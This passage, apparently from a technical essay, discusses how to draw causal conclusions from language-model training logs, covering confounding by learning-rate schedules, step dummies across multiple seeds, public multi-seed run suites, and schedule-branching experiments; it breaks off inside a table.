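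The assumption mostly holds for deterministic drivers. The token count, the remaining budget and a cosine decay are all smooth functions of the step count. An abrupt change in batch size or data mixture is an exact function of the step count, but not a smooth one. The learning rate can be a hidden confounder in this model, but it cannot be an observed variable, because the noise $\varepsilon_i$ in each observed variable must have non-zero variance.

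The assumption fails for run-specific states. Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of confounder:

| Kind of confounder | Definition | Example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo confounder | a smooth function of time | tokens seen |
| Stationary confounder | a fixed distribution, but not a smooth function of time | difficulty of the batch, if the data mixture is constant |
| Nonstationary confounder | a changing distribution, and not a smooth function of time | weight norm, curvature |

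In a single log, every column, including the weight norm, has exactly one value at each step, so only the smoothness requirement makes the assumption restrictive. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the degree of smoothness in advance or estimating it from the data, for example by cross-validation. Neither method can show that a slow change in the weights came from the recipe and would recur with another seed.

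The model also differs from training in how it generates data. It draws time points at random, generates a row of data for each and then sorts the rows by time, so no row influences the next. In training, the weights at each row carry over from the previous row. Huang and colleagues describe an extension to lagged effects, but *Causal Discovery in Financial Markets* (2023) gives a simple example in which that extension would find an incorrect graph. The paper proposes another algorithm for time series, CD-NOTS.

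Günther and colleagues adapt the assumption for J-PCMCI+, whose step dummies require several runs. They require that the functions of time cannot be inverted, meaning that the step cannot be worked out from the driver. The token count violates this requirement because it identifies the step exactly. The learning rate violates it during warmup but not over the whole running example. The functions need not be smooth, so abrupt changes of batch size are allowed. Günther and colleagues state that their method cannot remove confounding by hidden system variables, which include the weights.

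### Linked clocks

Training has several clocks that differ only in where they start or in which direction they run. The same holds for the demographers' age, period and cohort, which satisfy the identity

$$\text{age} = \text{period} - \text{cohort}.$$

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) shows which combination of effects each type of study can estimate. Let $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ be the per-year linear effects of age, period and cohort. A survey that compares people of different ages in one year estimates $\alpha-\gamma$, because older people also belong to earlier cohorts. A study that follows one cohort estimates $\alpha+\pi$, because its members get older as the calendar advances.

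A training run resembles the study of one cohort. If the engineers switch to a new data mixture at step 6,000, then

$$\text{steps on the new mixture} = \text{step count} - 6{,}000.$$

Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 over the 1,000 steps after the switch, or by 0.0001 per step. This slope is the sum of the effects of training on the new mixture and of training in general. As with the learning rate and the step count during warmup, any split between the two fits the data equally well. The analyst can use the rows before the switch to separate them only by assuming that the loss would have continued along its earlier path without the switch.

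The problem is worse in a single training run than in most demographic data. Demographers can separate the curved parts of the three effects because their tables contain many cohorts. In a single run, any curved function of the number of steps on the new mixture is also a curved function of the step count, so we cannot separate even the curved parts.

### Step count as an index

Many demographers regard age, period and cohort as labels for other causes. Fosse and Winship quote Clogg, who in 1982 called them "merely indicators of other variables". Fosse and Winship add that no direct intervention could change a person's cohort while holding age and period constant. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, similarly object to causal graphs that treat time as a cause. They compare such graphs with the textbook claim that altitude affects temperature, where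 an experiment would require raising a city. Huang and colleagues likewise do not treat their time index as a causal variable, although their algorithm draws arrows from it.

Suppose an engineer edits the step counter in the training software, changing it from 5,000 to 6,000 in the running example. The learning rate would fall from 0.000587 to 0.000413 because the program calculates it from the counter. Adam's correction factors would also change, but negligibly this late in training. The weights, their curvature and Adam's running averages would stay the same, and the network would not have learned anything from the 1,000 skipped batches. The loss would therefore not jump to the value it would have reached after 1,000 more updates.

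Editing the step counter is a well-defined intervention, but its effect is much narrower than what the coefficient on step count measures. That coefficient also includes the effect of everything the network learned between one step and another. An arrow from step count to loss in a causal diagram is best read as shorthand for all these processes.

A possible remedy is to measure the processes themselves. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, examine a method that replaces one of the demographic clocks with variables through which it acts, such as smoking or the use of statins. In the linear case, the analyst first estimates the effect $a_k$ of the clock on each of these variables, and then the effect $b_k$ of each variable on the outcome. The effect of the clock is the sum of the products:

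$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \cdots + a_Kb_K .$$

If the weight norm rises by 0.01 per step and each unit of weight norm lowers the loss by 0.002, weight norm growth lowers the loss by 0.00002 per step. The method works because the intermediate variables also respond to other causes, so they vary independently of step count. This is true of the weight norm and curvature but not of the token count or the batch-size plan.

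Bijlsma and colleagues warn that estimates will be biased if the set of intermediate variables is incomplete, if another clock also affects one of them, or if something else affects both an intermediate variable and the outcome. They think a complete set is unlikely even for one clock. A training log is unlikely to avoid these problems, since the weights affect almost every metric an analyst could record. For question B, adding measured states to the controls can still reduce confounding, provided the gradient norm did not cause the changes in those states.

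### Gradient norms without a decay schedule

If the learning-rate schedule produced all the trends in a training log, they should disappear when the learning rate stays constant. Schedule-Free Learning provides a partial check. It keeps the warmup but replaces the later decay with an average of the weights. The optimizer updates one set of weights, $z_t$, and keeps their running average:

$$\bar z_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar z_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,z_{t+1} .$$

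It computes each gradient at a mixture of $z_t$ and the average $\bar z_t$, typically $0.1z_t + 0.9\bar z_t$. The average is the model that the researchers evaluate and keep.

In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) trained language models with this method at two weight decay settings. At 0.05, a typical value for AdamW, the gradient norm more than doubled during training. At 0.002 it stayed much flatter, and the loss was clearly lower. With ordinary AdamW and a linear decay schedule, the gradient norm changed by only 25 per cent after warmup. Removing the decay schedule therefore did not remove the trend, and at the higher weight decay the trend was larger than with a conventional schedule. Because this method's learning rate is constant after warmup, controlling for it would remove none of the trend.

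Defazio attributes the rise to the averaging. With a constant learning rate and enough weight decay, the weights $z_t$ stay close to the surface of a sphere, and an average of points on a sphere lies inside it. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71. In one experiment, the norm of the averaged weights fell by about half before levelling off. In normalized layers, smaller weights produce larger gradients, so the gradient norm rises. At the lower weight decay, the weights grow enough to offset this.

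The averaging in the experiment still follows a deterministic schedule, because the weight given to each new $z_t$ falls from 1 per cent around step 100 to 0.01 per cent around step 10,000. The results show that the gradient norm can trend without a decaying learning rate, but not that it would do so without any influence fixed by the step count. They also show that the size of the trend can depend on weight decay, which is constant within a run, so including it in a regression on one log would not help.

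Defazio then made the step size inversely proportional to a smoothed measure of the gradient's size. At the higher weight decay, this matched the best earlier loss without the weights growing steadily. With this change, the learning rate depends on the run's own past gradients, because an unusually large gradient lowers the rate at later steps. Controlling for the learning rate in such a run therefore carries the same risk as controlling for the effective learning rate.

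## Comparing several runs at the same step

In a single run, every workable control for time requires an assumption about the shape of the shared trend. Training the same model several times removes the need for that assumption. If ten runs share a schedule and differ only in seed, the analyst has ten rows for step 5,000 and can check whether runs with an unusually high gradient norm at that step go on to have an unusually high loss, which is a direct approach to question B.

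### Step dummies and run effects

Economists call data of this kind a panel: several units observed over the same periods. For run $r$ at step $t$, the panel version of the Granger regression is

$$Y_{r,t} = \alpha_r + \delta_t + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\,Y_{r,t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} c_j\,X_{r,t-j} + e_{r,t} .$$

The run effect $\alpha_r$ is a constant for each run, and $\delta_t$ is the coefficient on the dummy for step $t$. The null hypothesis is still that every $c_j$ is zero.

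Nobody needs to estimate 10,000 step coefficients to fit this. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, including the step dummies gives the same slopes as subtracting from every variable its mean across runs at that step. Suppose the gradient norm is $X_{r,t} = f(t) + u_{r,t}$, where $f$ is the combined influence of everything that the runs share. Then

$$X_{r,t} - \bar X_t = \big(f(t) + u_{r,t}\big) - \big(f(t) + \bar u_t\big) = u_{r,t} - \bar u_t .$$

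Subtracting the mean across runs at each step removes the shared influence exactly, whether it is a cosine, a delayed response to a cut in the learning rate, a jump where the batch size doubles, or all of these together. In the earlier example of two unrelated metrics with a cosine trend, subtracting a straight line left a correlation of 0.42, while subtracting the mean of even two runs leaves an expected correlation of zero.

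The influence must be additive and equally strong in every run. If a driver multiplies the gradient norm by the same factor in all runs, taking logarithms first makes its effect additive.

Ten runs of 10,000 steps give 100,000 rows. The step dummies and run effects use up 10,009 coefficients, which leaves 89,991 degrees of freedom before counting the lags. With two runs, the degrees of freedom are about half the number of rows. An analyst who subtracts the means by hand and then runs an ordinary regression has to correct for this, because the software will calculate the degrees of freedom as if no means had been subtracted. Without the correction, $F$ is about 11 per cent too large with ten runs and twice as large as it should be with two. Errors that persist within a run also make the rows less informative than the same number of independent rows.

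Run effects introduce a separate bias in a regression with lagged outcomes. They subtract each run's average over all its steps, which includes later values, so the lagged loss becomes correlated with the error term. The economist Stephen Nickell analysed this bias in 1981. With a single lag whose true coefficient is $b$, the bias is roughly $-(1+b)/(T-1)$ for $T$ rows per run, and adding runs does not reduce it. For $b = 0.9$, it is about −0.04 with 50 checkpoints and −0.0002 with 10,000 rows. Subtracting the mean across runs at each step does not cause this bias, because the errors at step $t$ are independent of what happened in any run before step $t$.

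### J-PCMCI+

Günther and colleagues use the same idea for causal discovery. Their motivating example is river runoff in several catchments that share large-scale weather. In a set of training logs, each run corresponds to a catchment and the schedule to the weather.

J-PCMCI+ divides the variables into three groups. System variables, such as the loss and the gradient norm, vary over time and between datasets. Temporal contexts, such as the learning rate, vary over time but are the same in every dataset. Spatial contexts, such as the altitude of a catchment, are constant within a dataset but differ between datasets. To stand in for any contexts the analyst did not record, the method adds a time dummy, with one indicator per step, and a space dummy, with one indicator per dataset. This works because the method assumes that every temporal context is a function of the step and every spatial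 context is a function of the dataset.

Controlling for the time dummy would wrongly delete the learning rate's link to the loss, the faithfulness failure described earlier. The algorithm avoids it by testing in a fixed order:

1. It finds candidate lagged causes among the metrics and the recorded temporal contexts, leaving out the dummies.
2. It tests the recorded contexts against the metrics, still without the dummies.
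3. It tests each dummy against each metric, controlling for the contexts found in step 2. A link that survives suggests a context that nobody recorded.
4. It tests the metrics against each other, controlling for the lagged causes, contexts and dummies found so far, and then orients as many links as it can.

With a test based on partial correlation, controlling for the dummies amounts to centring the data, which is what the panel regression does.

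Their consistency theorem states that the algorithm recovers the correct graph over the metrics and recorded contexts as the numbers of datasets and time steps both go to infinity. Both must grow because the data contain only one row per run for each step dummy and one row per step for each run effect. The theorem also assumes that the metrics do not influence the contexts, that no hidden context causes both a recorded context and a metric or mediates the effect of one on the other, and that faithfulness holds among the variables other than the dummies. Finally, it assumes that the data include every system variable, which is not true of a log that omits the weights.

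For question B, a corollary shows that an analyst can treat recorded contexts as hidden and, under the same assumptions, still recover the correct links among the metrics. The learning-rate column can therefore be left out of the analysis.

The main simulations used linear systems with five system variables and three contexts, tested at the 5 per cent level, with 50 simulated systems per setting. In the comparison most relevant here, half of the contexts were hidden. Günther and colleagues plot the false positive rates instead of tabulating them, and describe two patterns:

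- Running PCMCI+ without dummies produced more false links between system variables, because the hidden contexts confounded them. J-PCMCI+ did about as well as a version that used only the dummies.
- With ten datasets, the false positive rate of J-PCMCI+ fell as the series got longer. With series of only ten steps, false positives remained inflated however many datasets the researchers added. They compare this to Nickell's bias.

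Training many seeds with only a few checkpoints each is therefore a poor design for this method. The linear simulations also gave each context the same effect in every dataset, so they did not cover runs that respond to the schedule with different strengths.

### Differences between runs that step dummies leave

Step dummies remove the average path of a hidden state across runs, but they leave each run's deviation from that path. In the earlier example, where both metrics contained the same deviation $d_t$, comparing runs at the same step leaves the residual correlation at 0.5. Using ten runs instead of one makes the false $F$ of about 140 about nine times as large, because the test has more rows.

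A run effect helps only if the deviation is constant over the run. The deviation also may not be the sum of one part due to the initial weights and another due to the data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a grid that paired the initial weights from ten seeds with the data orders from the same ten seeds. How well a seed's original run generalized after fine-tuning did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). This suggests that initial weights and data order interact, but only tentatively, because each pairing was pretrained only once. If the interaction is real, dummies for initialization and data order would not capture what makes a run unusual.

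**Unequal responses to the schedule.** Suppose the shared trend has strength $\lambda_r$ in run $r$:

$$X_{r,t} = \lambda_r f(t) + u_{r,t}, \qquad Y_{r,t} = \lambda_r f(t) + v_{r,t} .$$

Subtracting the mean leaves $(\lambda_r - \bar\lambda)f(t)$ in both metrics. If $f$ is the cosine from before, the noise has variance 0.01, and the strengths $\lambda_r$ have mean 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, the leftover trend has variance 0.005. The two unrelated metrics then have a correlation of about 0.33. Interactive fixed effects, a method from econometrics, can remove the leftover trend by giving each run its own multiple of a common trend, but the analyst has to estimate both the trend and the multiples from the data.

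Runs with the same schedule can end with very different losses. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight language-model runs that shared the same warmup and cosine decay and differed only in initialization and data order. Five converged to a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the worst run's final loss was about 0.7 higher than those of the five converged runs, which were within 0.04 of each other.

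One such run also affects the comparison for the others. If the loss in one of ten runs spikes by 1.0, the mean at that step rises by 0.1, and each of the other nine appears to dip by 0.1. If the gradient norm spikes in the same run, the other nine appear to dip in both metrics at the same step. Dropping the failed runs can also distort the estimate, because it selects runs by their final loss, which the gradient norm may have affected.

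The spread between runs also changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differed between language models trained with different seeds. The models started with similar, nearly uniform predictions, then converged sharply, diverged sharply and slowly converged again, although the smaller ones never completed the last phase. Step dummies equalize the means at each step but not the spread. If the gradient norm follows a similar pattern, a single pooled coefficient will depend mostly on the steps where the runs differ most.

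### The same transition at different steps

Two runs can go through identical changes and still differ at a given step because one is ahead of the other. Suppose a network learns a skill, and both its gradient norm and its loss then drop from 1 to 0. Run A learns it at step 4,000 and run B at step 4,500. Neither metric affects the other. The table applies to each metric:

| Steps | Run A | Run B | Mean | A minus mean | B minus mean |
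|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 to 4,499 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| From 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For 500 steps, run B is above the mean in both metrics and run A is below it in both. If each metric has independent noise with variance 0.01, the two metrics' deviations from the mean have a correlation of about 0.70 over the whole 10,000 steps. A Granger test with five lags of each metric gives an $F$ of roughly 160, against a threshold of 2.2, because past gradient norms help show which run has already learned the skill.

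The step dummies remove all the confounding before the transition in run A and after the one in run B. The false result comes entirely from the 5 per cent of steps between the two transitions. This would be visible in a plot of the deviations against the step count, but not in the pooled coefficient.

How much runs differ in progress at the same step depends on the task. Hu and colleagues studied 40 modular-addition runs. The two that took the shortest path through the hidden states converged at epoch 1,810 on average, the 34 on the most common path at epoch 2,950, and the four on the longest at epoch 5,450. Comparing these runs at epoch 3,000 would mix networks that had generalized with networks that had not. In the same study, the CIFAR-100 runs stayed nearly aligned.

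Language models are usually closer to the second case. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of hidden Markov model to 50 runs of 143,000 steps. The table shows the average step of each transition between states, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Parameters | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
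| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

At the three smaller sizes, the spread is at most about 2.5 per cent of the run. In the running example, that would be about 250 steps, half the gap between runs A and B. At 410 million parameters the spread is far larger, even though the figures exclude two runs with loss spikes. These states summarize statistics of the weights, so individual skills could be more or less synchronized than the table suggests. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found only slight differences among its four seeds in the boundaries between developmental stages.

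An analyst can try to fix the problem by aligning the runs on the transition, so that the dummies mark steps before and after it. In the example, this would completely remove the false association. But if a high gradient norm makes the transition come earlier, alignment also removes that effect, which is part of the answer to question B.

### Bias amplification

Holding the step fixed can make the bias from a remaining confounder worse. Suppose that the gradient norm has a variance of 1 and that the step accounts for 90 per cent of it. A run-specific state affects both the gradient norm and the loss, and the covariance between the gradient norm and the state's contribution to the loss is 0.02. Suppose also that the step affects the loss only through the gradient norm. Leaving out lags, the bias in the slope is this covariance divided by the variance of the gradient norm that the regression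 uses:

$$\text{without step dummies: } \frac{0.02}{1} = 0.02, \qquad \text{with step dummies: } \frac{0.02}{0.1} = 0.2 .$$

The dummies remove nine tenths of the variance in the gradient norm. Under these assumptions, everything they remove is harmless and all the variance from the confounder remains, so the bias is ten times as large. In general, the bias is multiplied by $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the candidate cause's variance that the step explains. This is also the formula for the variance inflation factor, so a high value is a sign of amplified bias as well as imprecision.

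The harmful case requires the step to have no other route to the loss, which is rarely true in training because the step count stands in for many processes. Suppose its other routes contribute $k f(t)$ to the loss, where $f(t)$ is the trend in the gradient norm. Without step dummies, the bias is then $0.9k + 0.02$. If $k$ is positive, the dummies reduce the bias once $k$ exceeds 0.2, which means the other routes add more than 0.2 to the loss for each unit rise in the trend. A language model's loss typically falls by several units during pretraining, mostly for reasons other than gradient size, so the shared trend is usually the larger source of bias over a whole run.

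Over a short window late in training, the loss may be almost flat while the gradient norm still climbs steeply as the learning rate approaches zero. The step then explains most of the variance in the gradient norm but little of the variance in the loss. If adding step dummies makes the estimate much larger in such a window, the dummies may have amplified bias, or they may have removed a trend that was hiding a real effect.

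### Public multi-seed suites

Few researchers can afford to train ten language models to test one hypothesis, but several groups have released suites of repeated runs. The most suitable is PolyPythias, for which van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs with new seeds to the original run at each of five model sizes. All runs of a given size share the same code, text corpus, hyperparameters and cosine schedule with warmup. The seed changes the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

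*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) includes three seeds for each of 25 text corpora at 14 model sizes. Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three complete runs. At smaller sizes, the second and third seeds stop at 25 per cent of the compute budget, so the later part of training again has only one run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) released 20 1-billion-parameter models, of which half vary only in initial weights and half only in data order. Van der Wal and colleagues also describe two older suites, MultiBERTs and a set of GPT-2 runs.

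| Suite | Runs | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues | 10 at each of 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters | 154 per run: step 0, powers of two up to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues | 3 for each of 350 pairs of corpus and size | more than 30,000 in all, about 29 per run |
| Signal and Noise, Heineman and colleagues | 20 at 1 billion parameters | 3,200 evaluated in all, about 160 per run |
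| MultiBERTs | 25 at one size | final model; 28 earlier checkpoints for 5 runs |
| GPT-2 runs | 10 across two sizes | 600 per run |

The GPT-2 suite has one fewer usable run than the table shows. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out one seed of the larger model because of a known fault.

Step dummies remove only what the runs have in common at each step, and that depends on what the seed changes. If the runs differ only in their initial weights and see the same batches in the same order, the dummies remove the average effect of each batch. They can't do this if the data order varies, because the runs then see different batches at the same step. PolyPythias also includes variants that change only the initialization or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*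 (2026) used them to track which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage, and found somewhat more variation between data orders than between initializations. Keeping the order fixed therefore removes a source of confounding but also some of the variation in the gradient norm that the test needs.

Unlike an ordinary log, saved checkpoints let an analyst compute the loss and gradient norm of every run on the same batch, which removes differences in batch difficulty from the measurements. However, PolyPythias checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a test that uses them cannot detect a gradient spike that precedes a loss spike by eight steps. Ten runs with 143 evenly spaced checkpoints each provide 1,430 rows per model size, which leaves 1,278 degrees of freedom after accounting for the step dummies and run effects.

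Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores vary a lot between seeds also vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, and they recommend the second measure as a substitute for the first because it takes less compute. The substitute works for judging how noisy a benchmark is, but it cannot replace repeated runs here, because the panel regression requires data on which runs were above the mean at each step.

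### Why the schedule's own effect stays out of reach

All this concerns question B. Runs with the same schedule add no information about question A, the effect of the schedule itself. At any given step, the learning rate is the same in every run, so subtracting the mean across runs removes it along with the other shared influences.

Agreement between seeds does not show that the schedule caused a pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much the models' internal representations of language changed from one checkpoint to the next. The change peaked around step 2,000, at the end of warmup, and then declined until the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. The pattern was similar at all five model sizes, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of one seed. But every run had also seen the same number of tokens at the same step, so the pattern could equally reflect how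 much the models had already learned.

Several runs make it possible to estimate how the coefficient on the gradient norm changes during training, by fitting a separate coefficient for each stretch of steps. The first-order formula for a gradient-descent update predicts that this coefficient rises and falls with the learning rate. Finding that pattern would be consistent with the theory, but it would not show that the learning rate was responsible, since anything else that changed with the step could have altered the coefficient in the same way.

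Pooling models of different sizes adds variation in learning rate, but it doesn't separate the effect of learning rate from the effect of size. In DataDecide, a formula sets the learning rate and batch size from the model's size, so models with different learning rates also differ in size.

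## Changing the schedule between runs

To answer question A, what effect the schedule has, an experimenter can train the same model on different schedules. Take cosine schedules of 10,000 and 20,000 steps, without warmup and with the same peak rate of 0.001. At step 5,000 they stand at

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{5{,}000\,\pi}{10{,}000}\right)=50\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{5{,}000\,\pi}{20{,}000}\right)\approx 85\%$$

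of the peak. Step 5,000 now has two possible learning rates, which gives the overlap that a single schedule lacks. If the experimenter assigns schedules to seeds at random, nothing about a run's weights or data can influence which schedule it follows. A systematic difference in loss between the two groups is then an effect of the schedule.

A few runs may be enough to compare schedules. Given the variation between seeds that Luo and colleagues measured, the difference in loss between two schedules with one run each would have a standard error of about 0.0014, far smaller than their best schedule's advantage over cosine decay.

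However, the two runs differ in more than their current learning rate. By step 5,000, the learning rates sum to about 4.09 on the short schedule and 4.75 on the long one, and the rate has fallen from its peak by 0.0005 and 0.00015 respectively. In the Multi-Power Law, both the sum and the past reductions affect the loss. The rate at step 5,000 cannot explain any of the difference in loss in that row, because the software computes the loss before it applies the update. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of following one schedule instead of the other, not the effect of the rate at a single step.

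Checkpoints with the same learning rate can still have different training histories. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that a checkpoint halfway through a cosine schedule is not equivalent to one halfway through a schedule twice as long. Both are at half the peak rate, but the second comes after twice as many steps.

### What each design identifies

| Design | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|
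| Schedules of different lengths, from the first step | Effect of the whole schedule up to the step compared |
| Branches from one checkpoint, with and without decay | Effect of the decay on that run, starting from that checkpoint |
| Small random changes to the rate | Average response to small changes around the schedule, at each delay |
| An abrupt drop within one run | Nothing, unless the analyst assumes how the loss would have continued |

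Two branches from one checkpoint share the weights, the optimizer's running averages and every earlier learning rate. If they also receive the same batches in the same order, they differ only in the learning rate after the branch. Suppose the experimenter saves a checkpoint of the running example after step 5,000 and halves the rate in one branch from step 5,001. The losses in row 5,001 are identical, and the first difference can appear in row 5,002. Halving the rate for a single update and then returning to the schedule would isolate the effect of the rate at that step, including any delayed effects.

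Branching a run takes little extra compute under a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main run that kept a constant learning rate after a 2,000-step warmup. Whenever the developers needed a finished model, they copied the current state and decayed the rate to zero in the copy only. In their earlier 100,000-step runs on a smaller model, a 20,000-step decay ended with a lower loss than cosine decay, and the length of the decay mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at the cosine schedule's minimum.

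If the total number of steps is fixed, a longer decay has to start earlier, so the measured effect of decay length includes the effect of training for fewer steps at the peak learning rate. Changing the shape of the decay also changes the average learning rate. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared decays of the form $1-s^a$, where $s$ is the fraction of the decay completed. An exponent of 0.5 did best, most others came close, and 0.1 and 0.2 did noticeably worse. Over the whole decay, the rate averages 33 per cent of its peak with an exponent of 0.5 but only 9 per cent with 0.1.

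The choice of branches to compare also matters. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, describes 40,000-step decay branches from several late checkpoints of one constant-rate run. The branches end at different steps, so comparing their final states mainly shows the effect of more training before the decay. Comparing each branch with the main run at the same step would measure the effect of the decay itself.

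A pair of branches shows the effect in only one run, and the effect may differ elsewhere. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) shows that, under warmup-stable-decay, a theoretical upper bound on the loss falls suddenly when the decay begins only if the gradient norms do not shrink to zero over training. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the branching with other seeds and at other steps.

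**Random perturbations.** The experimenter could instead toss a coin at each step to decide whether to multiply the scheduled learning rate by 1.1 or 0.9. The tosses are independent of the weights and of each other, so regressing the loss on them separates the response at each delay. Regressing on the lags of a smooth schedule cannot do this. But the response would be tiny. At step 5,000 of the running example, with a gradient norm of 1 and plain gradient descent, a 10 per cent change in one update alters the next loss by about 0.00006 at most, to first order. If the noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error after 10,000 steps is 0.001, and detecting the effect would take more than 10 million steps.

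Keeping each change for 500 steps would let its effect build up but leave only 20 independent changes in the run. Either way, the result applies to rates near the schedule, not to a doubled rate.

### An abrupt drop within one run

Some schedules cut the learning rate sharply at a chosen step $c$. An analyst with a single log might treat the cut as a natural experiment and fit

$$Y_t = f(t) + \beta\,\mathbf 1\{t>c\} + e_t ,$$

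where $f$ is a smooth curve and $\beta$ is the jump at the cut. Economists call this design regression discontinuity in time. It assumes that everything else that affects the loss changes smoothly at $c$. In Xu's log this assumption fails, because the dataset changed at the same step as the schedule.

*Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2017) examines 14 economic studies that use this design, many of them about air pollution. An ordinary regression discontinuity compares many units just above and just below a threshold, such as power plants near a legal size limit. A single time series has only one observation at each moment, so the analyst has to include observations far from the threshold. Most of the 14 studies used at least two years of data, and much else can change in that time.

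Serial dependence makes this worse. If a fraction $\alpha$ of pollution remains from one day to the next, a policy that changes daily emissions by $\beta$ changes pollution by $\beta$ on the first day, $\beta+\alpha\beta$ on the second and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ eventually. Hausman and Rapson simulated this with $\beta=-0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$, which gives a long-run effect of −2.0. A straight-line fit to 30 days on each side gave an average estimate of −0.65, between the immediate and long-run effects. A polynomial fitted to eight years of data gave −1.91. Including the previous day's pollution in the regression can recover both effects, but only if the model of the dependence is correct.

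Flexible curves can also produce estimates outside the range of true effects. In another simulation, Hausman and Rapson added an effect of −0.2 to real ozone measurements and removed the effect after a year. The polynomial estimate averaged −0.27 because the curve bent to fit the later recovery. The 30-day fit averaged −0.19 but was much noisier.

The first loss logged after the cut comes from weights the network reached at the old rate, so the cut's immediate effect is exactly zero. As the window narrows, $\beta$ therefore tends to zero, however large the eventual effect. The benefit builds gradually, as it did in the experiment behind the Multi-Power Law.

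The early response can even have the opposite sign. *BrachistoneLR* (2026) reports that accuracy sometimes fell temporarily after tenfold cuts in the learning rate, but not with smooth schedules. The weight norm may still be adjusting much later. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the adjustment time under ordinary weight decay is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the norm takes ten times as many steps to adjust after a tenfold cut.

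To estimate the effect after 3,000 steps, the analyst has to extend the old loss curve 3,000 steps past the cut. A branch kept at the old rate would supply that curve without an assumption about its shape. Without such a branch, some of Hausman and Rapson's checks still help. The analyst can vary the curve and the window, repeat the analysis at steps where nothing changed, and test for serial dependence in the rows before the cut.

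Hausman and Rapson also worry that people may anticipate a policy and change their behaviour early. A network cannot anticipate a cut in the learning rate, but an engineer may make the cut because the loss has stalled. Such cuts tend to follow unusually high losses, some of which would have come down anyway.

### Gradient norms under different schedules

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared schedules across several optimizers on 124-million-parameter language models. With cosine and linear decay, the gradient norm rose during training for most optimizers. With warmup-stable-decay, it stayed flatter and ended lower. The exceptions were Lion and Signum, whose updates use only the sign of each component of a smoothed gradient. Their gradient norms followed a bump-shaped curve and fell sharply during the final decay.

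Semenov and colleagues followed a rule of thumb for warmup-stable-decay, decaying the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of training and setting its peak at half that of the cosine schedule. The lower peak probably does not explain the lower gradient norms, because in a separate comparison of peak rates under cosine decay, lower peaks led to higher gradient norms, except with Lion and Signum. Running both schedules with the same peak would test this directly.

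Defazio also compared schedules on an image network. With a constant learning rate, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in each normalized layer settled at its predicted value and stayed there for the rest of the 100 epochs. With cosine decay, the ratio rose steeply near the end. But only the cosine run used momentum, so this comparison also changed more than the schedule.

### Why the learning rate is not an instrument for the gradient norm

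These comparisons show that the schedule changes the gradient norm. It is tempting to use that variation to answer question B, whether the gradient norm affects the loss. Economists do something similar with an **instrument**, a variable that shifts the candidate cause for reasons unrelated to the confounders. With two randomly assigned schedules, the instrumental estimate would be

$$\frac{\text{difference in average loss}}{\text{difference in average gradient norm}} .$$

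A valid instrument must affect the candidate cause, share no causes with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the candidate cause. A randomly assigned schedule meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The learning rate multiplies every update, so changing the schedule would change the loss even if the gradient norm stayed the same.

Suppose the gradient norm has no effect on the loss. A lower learning rate raises the average gradient norm by 0.5 and, by damping the oscillation of the weights, lowers the loss by 0.05. The instrumental estimate is then $-0.05/0.5=-0.1$, so each unit of gradient norm appears to lower the loss by 0.1. Adding more runs would reduce the variance of this estimate without removing its bias.

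Published experiments show how much such estimates can differ. The first three rows below come from Semenov and colleagues, and the last comes from Defazio's experiment with corrected weight decay on a language model of similar size.

| Change between runs | Gradient norm late in training | Final loss | Apparent effect of a higher gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to warmup-stable-decay, most optimizers | lower | higher | lowers the loss |
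| Weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, AdamW, short runs | higher | lower | lowers the loss |
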